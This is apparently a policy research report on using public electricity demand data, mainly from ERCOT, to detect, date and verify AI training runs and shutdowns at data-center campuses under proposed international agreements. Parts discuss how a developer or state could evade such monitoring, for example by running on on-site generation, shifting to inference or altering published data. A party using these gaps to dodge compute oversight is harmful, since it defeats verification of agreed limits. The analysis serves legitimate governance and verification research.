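Grid operators increasingly want data centers to use less power when supplies are tight. *ERCOT Operations* (Butler, 2026) describes a system ERCOT was building to send large customers instructions to cut their power use. The first version covers certain customers located with power plants. ERCOT plans to add customers with enough backup generation to cover at least half their load, and others that volunteer to cut early.

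The resulting drops in demand would be unrelated to the start or end of a training run. An analyst can check for them by comparing their timing with ERCOT's emergency notices and power prices, although a cut a customer makes privately may match neither.

Cuts to the computing itself are likely to be smaller. In a Phoenix trial, Emerald AI, Nvidia and their partners paused some jobs and slowed some chips. Li reports that this cut the power use of a 256-chip cluster by about a quarter for three hours. Li estimates that pausing all low-priority work in Alibaba's much larger fleet would save only 6.4% of total power on average. At a 300 MW campus, that would be about 19 MW, too little to see in most zones.

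A data center's response to a curtailment request would not show whether its chips were training a model. Meier and colleagues call training a promising source of flexibility in their main text, because no customer is waiting for an immediate answer, but in an appendix they rate its flexibility as low, because training takes a long time and is sensitive to interruption. Both points are reasonable. Whether a developer would cut power use during training probably depends on whether it values a few hours of progress more than the payment or faster grid connection it gets for being flexible.

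Brief reductions in power use matter more for dating a training run than for finding it. If a 300 MW campus cut its power use by a quarter for three hours once a month, its monthly average would fall by only about 0.3 MW. But if the cut came just as one run ended and another began, the analyst might place the change on the wrong day.

### How far should a 100 MW step change an analyst's view?

Bayes' rule shows how to combine a step in demand with what the analyst already knew:

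P(run given step) = P(step given run) × P(run) ÷ P(step)

P(run) is the probability, before looking at the data, that a run began that month. P(step) is the probability of seeing a step from any cause.

The following example uses a training run of about 100 MW in a zone where demand averages 2 GW. The zone is small enough for a 100 MW step to stand out. All the probabilities in the example are illustrative.

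| | No known AI campus | Known AI campus |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a run begins in a given month | 0.1% | 5% |
| Chance of a 100 MW step if a run begins | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of a 100 MW step if no run begins | 5% | 10% |
| **Chance of a run after seeing the step** | **1%** | **21%** |
| **Chance of a run after seeing no step** | **0.05%** | **2.8%** |

The chance of a step in demand when a run begins is only 50%, because many runs replace other work. Steps without a run are more likely in the zone with a campus, because the campus also opens new halls and changes its other work.

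For the zone with a campus, the calculation is:

0.50 × 0.05 ÷ (0.50 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) ≈ 0.21

When the analyst already knows of a campus, the step makes a training run about four times as likely, but another cause is still more probable. Without a known campus, the step raises the probability tenfold, to only 1%. Most of the difference comes from knowing the campus exists, which the analyst would have learned from permits or satellite images.

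The starting probabilities are hard to choose. Data centers made up only about 8% of the demand that ERCOT could assign to a type of large customer in early 2025, which suggests that an unexplained step in demand in Texas probably had another cause. By May 2026, however, data centers made up about 89% of the 438 GW of large loads seeking a connection, so new loads are more likely than existing ones to be data centers. Many of these data centers will not train AI, and even AI sites use much of their power for work other than training. Google said in 2022 that inference accounted for 60% of its AI energy use, according to the NERC white paper, but that was before much of the growth in large language models.

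More evidence about the campus can change the answer considerably. If satellite images showed that no new hall had opened, the analyst might lower the chance of a step without a run from 10% to 3%, which would raise the probability of a run to 47%. If instead runs at the campus nearly always replaced similar work, the chance of a step when a run began might be only 10%, the same as the original 10% without a run, and the probability of a run would stay at 5%.

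A month without a step lowers the probability of a run at the known campus from 5% to 2.8%. To nearly rule out a run, the analyst would need good reason to believe that a run would have raised grid demand. For example, if the campus had no other work for its chips and no power supply of its own, a run might have a 95% chance of causing a step, and a month without a step would lower the probability of a run to about 0.3%.

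## What could public demand data add to the oversight of AI training?

Public demand data could give outsiders an inexpensive way to check for large, announced changes at known campuses, especially a shutdown during an agreed pause. The data can't reliably reveal a hidden training run, and they add little where a regulator can already read a campus's meter. Proposals for verifying limits on AI training include power monitoring, but they mostly mean monitoring through campus meters or utilities' customer records.

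### Where power monitoring fits in verification proposals

Verification means checking that a company or country keeps to an agreed limit, such as a cap on the computation in a training run. In *Are you secretly training AI?*, Cankaya (2024) suggested that a developer might hide any one physical sign of a large run, but that its power use, cooling equipment and network activity together would make it detectable.

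*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight more detailed proposals for international agreements. Power monitoring is a common measure in them, though not the most common.

| Measure | Proposals that include it, out of eight |
|---|---|
| On-site inspectors | 7 |
| Register of chip locations | 7 |
| Satellite images | 6 |
| Power consumption monitoring | 5 |
| Whistleblower protections | 5 |

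*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), one of the eight, favors tracking chips over searching for secret data centers. Only a few companies make the chips, while a run might be spread over many small sites that are hard to find. Scher and Thiergart also expect it to be difficult to tell what chips are doing from their power use if a well-resourced government is trying to cheat.

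*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, proposes that inspectors be continuously present at sites that countries have declared, supplemented by measurements including power, heat and network traffic. According to the draft's notes, these measurements are expected to provide only "some clues" about a data center's operations.

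Koopmanschap and Barten consider how small an undeclared data center could be and still stand out. One with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 MW around the clock, which a utility would notice in its customer records. But it would be hard to distinguish from other steady loads, such as the 137 US crypto-mining sites identified by EIA, which have an average capacity of 75 MW.

Satellite images are more distinctive at that size because they show the cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier that recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed every smaller one. Chip records cover more of the total. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has identified the facilities for only 15%.

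Public hourly data are much less sensitive than any of these. Even with a known date, an analyst could reliably find only steps of at least 200 MW in ERCOT's West zone, 20 times the size of a 10 MW site. Koopmanschap and Barten value power monitoring mainly as an independent check on satellite images, because a building that looks ordinary may still use an unusual amount of electricity. Zonal totals could provide this check only for very large sites, which satellites are already good at finding.

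An advantage of public data is that nobody has to visit the site. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes on-site inspection as the gold standard in arms control, but notes that Soviet objections to it delayed agreements during the Cold War. The agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites, overflights and seismographs instead.

Unlike satellite images, demand data come from the country being monitored, which could stop publishing them or alter them. Altering them convincingly would take some work, at least in the US, where operators calculate demand from generation and interchange. To hide a 600 MW campus, an operator would also have to understate generation by 600 MW or misreport flows to neighboring areas, and the altered figures might then not match separate records of power-plant output.

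### Checking a developer's stated power and dates

Suppose a developer announces that a new campus in ERCOT's West zone began drawing 400 MW on March 1. Under the earlier assumptions, comparing the 30 days before that date with the 30 days after gives a standard error of about 82 MW. If the claim is true, the measured step should fall between about 240 and 560 MW in 95% of cases. The test could show that the claim was far off, but it couldn't distinguish 400 MW from 300 MW. In the illustrative 2 GW zone, the range would be about 360 to 440 MW.

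The analyst could also roughly check the start date. If a critic said that the campus had started a week later, the analyst could compare demand in the disputed week with demand in the month before. The standard error would be about 130 MW, so a 400 MW load, about three times that, would be detectable. A dispute over a single day would be much harder to settle.

The developer would have to state how much power it expected to use, because average consumption is typically only 60 to 80% of capacity. A campus accurately described as "500 MW" might therefore raise demand by only 300 to 400 MW. Building the campus in stages would make both the size and the date of the increase harder to determine.

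Texas may give developers a reason to request more realistic amounts of power. *The Texas Energy Reference Design* (2026), from the Washington research organization CSIS, describes a draft rule requiring a deposit of $50,000 per megawatt early in the connection process. The developer of a 500 MW project would post $25 million and could lose about $20 million of it by withdrawing or reducing its request. That penalty would discourage inflated requests, though a developer's honest estimate can still exceed what the campus eventually uses.

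This check is worth doing because it costs almost nothing, and a large mismatch would justify further questions.

### Deciding when to ask for meter data

A regulator could also request a campus's confidential meter readings when public demand data show an unexplained step. Under the illustrative probabilities used earlier for a small zone, about 12 of every 100 months of data from zones with a known AI campus would contain a 100 MW step. About 2.5 of those steps would come from new training runs, and another 2.5 runs would start without a step. The regulator would make about five requests for each run it found and would miss half the runs.

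In zones without a known campus, it would make about 100 requests for each run. Most would go to utilities whose customers had nothing to do with AI.

Five requests for meter data per training run might be acceptable, but a regulator with the power to demand this data could collect it continuously from every known campus. Using public demand data to trigger requests is more useful where the law requires grounds for a request, or where a journalist or researcher wants to persuade a regulator to investigate.

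The regulator would also need to ask for the right kind of data. In Texas, billing data for large customers come in 15-minute intervals, which would show the size and date of a step in demand but not what the electricity was used for. Kimpson and colleagues tested a method that looks for the roughly once-a-second rhythm of training. With at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second, it caught at least 96% of simulated training runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false-alarm rate.

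A day has 288 five-minute periods, so a 1% false-positive rate would produce about three false alarms a day at a site that was only doing inference. A regulator would have to combine results from many periods before acting. Other work with a regular rhythm could also trigger the method. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), published six months before the researchers' paper, noted that no study had measured false-positive rates for detecting training from power use. The researchers have tested their method in simulations but not on power readings from a real facility, so a regulator couldn't yet rely on the error rate.

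Total energy use is a weaker guide. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that it puts only a loose limit on how much undeclared computation a site could have done.

### Confirming a shutdown during an agreed pause

A shutdown is much easier to test for than the start of an unknown run. The analyst knows the place, the date and roughly how far demand should fall, so doesn't have to search many dates or guess what work the chips were doing before. Such a test could be useful because Koopmanschap and Barten suggest powering chips off, and verifying that they stay off, where other checks can't show that their use is permitted.

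The next table compares four possibilities for a hypothetical campus in ERCOT's West zone that draws 600 MW from the grid and agrees to stop. The comparison uses demand from the 30 days before and the 30 days after the shutdown.

| What happens at the campus | Fall in grid demand | Fall divided by the 82 MW standard error |
|---|---|---|
| The operator cuts all power | 600 MW | 7.3 |
| The chips stay on but idle | about 460 MW | 5.6 |
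| The chips switch from training to inference | about 60 MW | 0.7 |
| The chips keep training on power generated on site | 600 MW | 7.3 |

Public demand data would clearly show whether a campus had shut down completely or left its chips idle. A pause that banned training but allowed inference would be almost impossible to confirm, because the campus could keep using nearly as much power. An agreement that relied on this data would therefore have to require the campus to power down.

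The analyst may not need to wait 30 days. If the operator cuts power within an hour, the analyst can compare the residual just before the cut with the residual just after it:

250 × √(2 × (1 − 0.95)) ≈ 79 MW

The 600 MW fall would be more than seven times this error. The fall would still be more than five times the error if the campus took two hours to power down, but only about twice the error over a full day. Fixing the hour of the shutdown would make the test much stronger, although the grid operator would need notice so it could reduce generation at the same time.

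On July 22, 2026, data centers in Northern Virginia tripped offline and removed 3.8 GW of load, the largest event of its kind in PJM's history (Howland 2026, *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*). Even if all of that load had returned after 20 minutes, the outage would have lowered one hourly demand value by almost 1.3 GW. In a zone of about 15 GW with the same percentage noise as ERCOT's West zone, that drop would be more than ten times the error in comparing neighboring hours.

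But a data center that drops off the grid may still be running on backup power, so the last row of the shutdown table is a serious possibility. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends infrared images for finding hidden data centers, and similar images could show that a supposedly idle campus was still giving off a lot of heat. Inspectors could also check the site directly.

Confirming that a campus stays off is also harder. If it restarted at 300 MW on an unannounced date, an analyst searching many dates in the West zone could miss the rise, because the smallest change they could reliably find is 390 MW. If other demand grew by 100 MW a month, total demand would be back at its old level after a six-month pause, even if the campus had stayed off. An announced restart would provide a second test, since demand should rise by about as much as it fell. For the months between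 shutdown and restart, an agreement would need on-site meters, inspectors or cameras.

### New reporting rules for large loads

US authorities are collecting much more information about large electricity customers than they did a few years ago, mainly for planning and reliability. Little of it is likely to be published as hourly data for a single campus.

Texas's 2025 Senate Bill 6 led to new rules for connecting customers of 75 MW or more. Under the law, large customers are also expected to cut their use in grid emergencies, Henry notes in *Large Load Update*. These cuts could serve as trial runs for the shutdown test if ERCOT published their timing and size, although other customers' demand would also be unusual during an emergency.

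In June 2026, the Texas regulator approved a process called Batch Zero, which studies the largest projects together instead of one at a time. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* reports that the governor then ordered checks on data-center projects' owners, expected power needs and plans for on-site generation. The information on on-site generation would fill a large gap in demand data. As of late August, ERCOT was still classifying projects and expected to finish the resulting transmission plan in fall 2027. The public mostly sees totals across many sites, which can't confirm one developer's claim. For example, ERCOT had observed 5.9 GW of large loads in operation by April.

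EIA is preparing a national survey of data centers. In 2026 it ran voluntary pilots in three regions, where it had identified 196 companies operating data centers (EIA, 2026). On November 27 it proposed an annual survey, Form EIA-872, for every data center with at least 1 MW of computing capacity. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that EIA expects about 1,400 responses a year and would publish only aggregate results. The public can comment until January 26, 2027, and the notice doesn't specify whether responding would be mandatory.

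Annual figures couldn't show when a training run took place, even if EIA published them for each site. A campus that used 300 MW all year would report the same energy as one that used 600 MW for six months and then shut down. The survey could still help an analyst estimate how likely a new load is to be a data center if EIA publishes totals for small enough regions.

Congress may have added a second source. 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), an article from a Taiwanese business news outlet, says that on December 1 Congress passed a bill requiring EIA to include computing sites in Form EIA-861, an existing survey of utilities. It also says that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has approved a requirement for utilities in PJM to report customers of 50 MW or more to a register of large loads. A public register with monthly consumption would be an improvement, but the article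 doesn't mention public access.

FERC ordered mandatory reliability standards for data centers and other computing loads in July (Patel, 2026, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*). The proposed standards would cover computing loads of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kilovolts or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November, and PJM filed a separate one (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). Grid operators are likely to be the main users of any data these standards produce.

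Two other proposals could supply information that demand data lack. MISO wants a separate category for large loads with at least 25 MW of computing equipment (Howland, 2026, *Large loads face reliability requirements under MISO proposal*). If MISO published hourly demand for that category, an analyst could exclude most factories immediately. The US Department of Energy has urged PJM to track whether large projects enter service, shrink or are canceled (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*). If PJM made those records public, analysts would no longer have to infer opening dates from satellite images.

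### Should grid operators publish finer data?

Developers have understandable reasons to object to public hourly data on their campuses. A competitor that saw a campus draw 300 MW for 90 days could estimate how many chips the run used and how much computation it took, and perhaps guess when a model would be ready. The data would also reveal the operating schedules of crypto miners and factories.

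Physical security is another concern, because live demand data for each substation might help an attacker choose where and when to cause the most disruption. ERCOT reported in June that a grid disturbance could disconnect more than 3.2 GW of large loads in Texas, according to Data Center Frontier. Satellite images and permits already show where the largest campuses are, so the added risk comes mostly from revealing how much power each one is using now.

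Delaying publication would remove most of that risk. ERCOT already waits 60 days before releasing detailed records of how it dispatches power plants. The same delay for campus data would hardly affect a check on an old announcement, but it would make a run in progress difficult to investigate. An analyst who also needed 30 days of data would get a result 90 days after the run began, when a 100-day run would be almost over. For a six-month pause, the result would arrive halfway through.

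A grid operator could protect commercial secrets better by publishing one hourly total for all the data centers in a zone, and withholding it where there were fewer than five, as ERCOT already does in its large-load reports. If, hypothetically, the data centers in a zone used 1,500 MW together and their total had a residual of 30 MW, an analyst could detect a step of about 25 MW at a known date, compared with 200 MW in the West zone's total demand.

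A 600 MW campus would still stand out in such a series, so its owner might reasonably say that the total offers little protection. Smaller companies would be much better hidden. Publishing the total is a sensible compromise for overseeing the largest training runs, especially with a delay of a month or two. If even that would reveal too much, grid operators could give researchers confidential access, as ERCOT did for studies of crypto mining.

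### Coverage outside the United States

Public demand data in some other countries are at least as frequent as in the United States, but they often cover large areas. Most European series cover whole countries, as does Britain's half-hourly series. Australia publishes five-minute demand for each region of its main electricity market. A 600 MW shutdown would be much easier to confirm in a small Australian region than in Britain's national total.

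Europe has also required data centers to disclose their energy use since 2024, according to devtake's *The US government is about to make data centers show their power*. These disclosures could help check a stated size, but not the date of a run.

China and several Gulf states don't appear to publish regional hourly demand data comparable to the US survey. Monthly or annual consumption figures might eventually reflect a very large campus, but they couldn't show when it started or stopped. Outsiders would have to rely on satellite images and chip records, or on an agreement that gave inspectors access to the meters.
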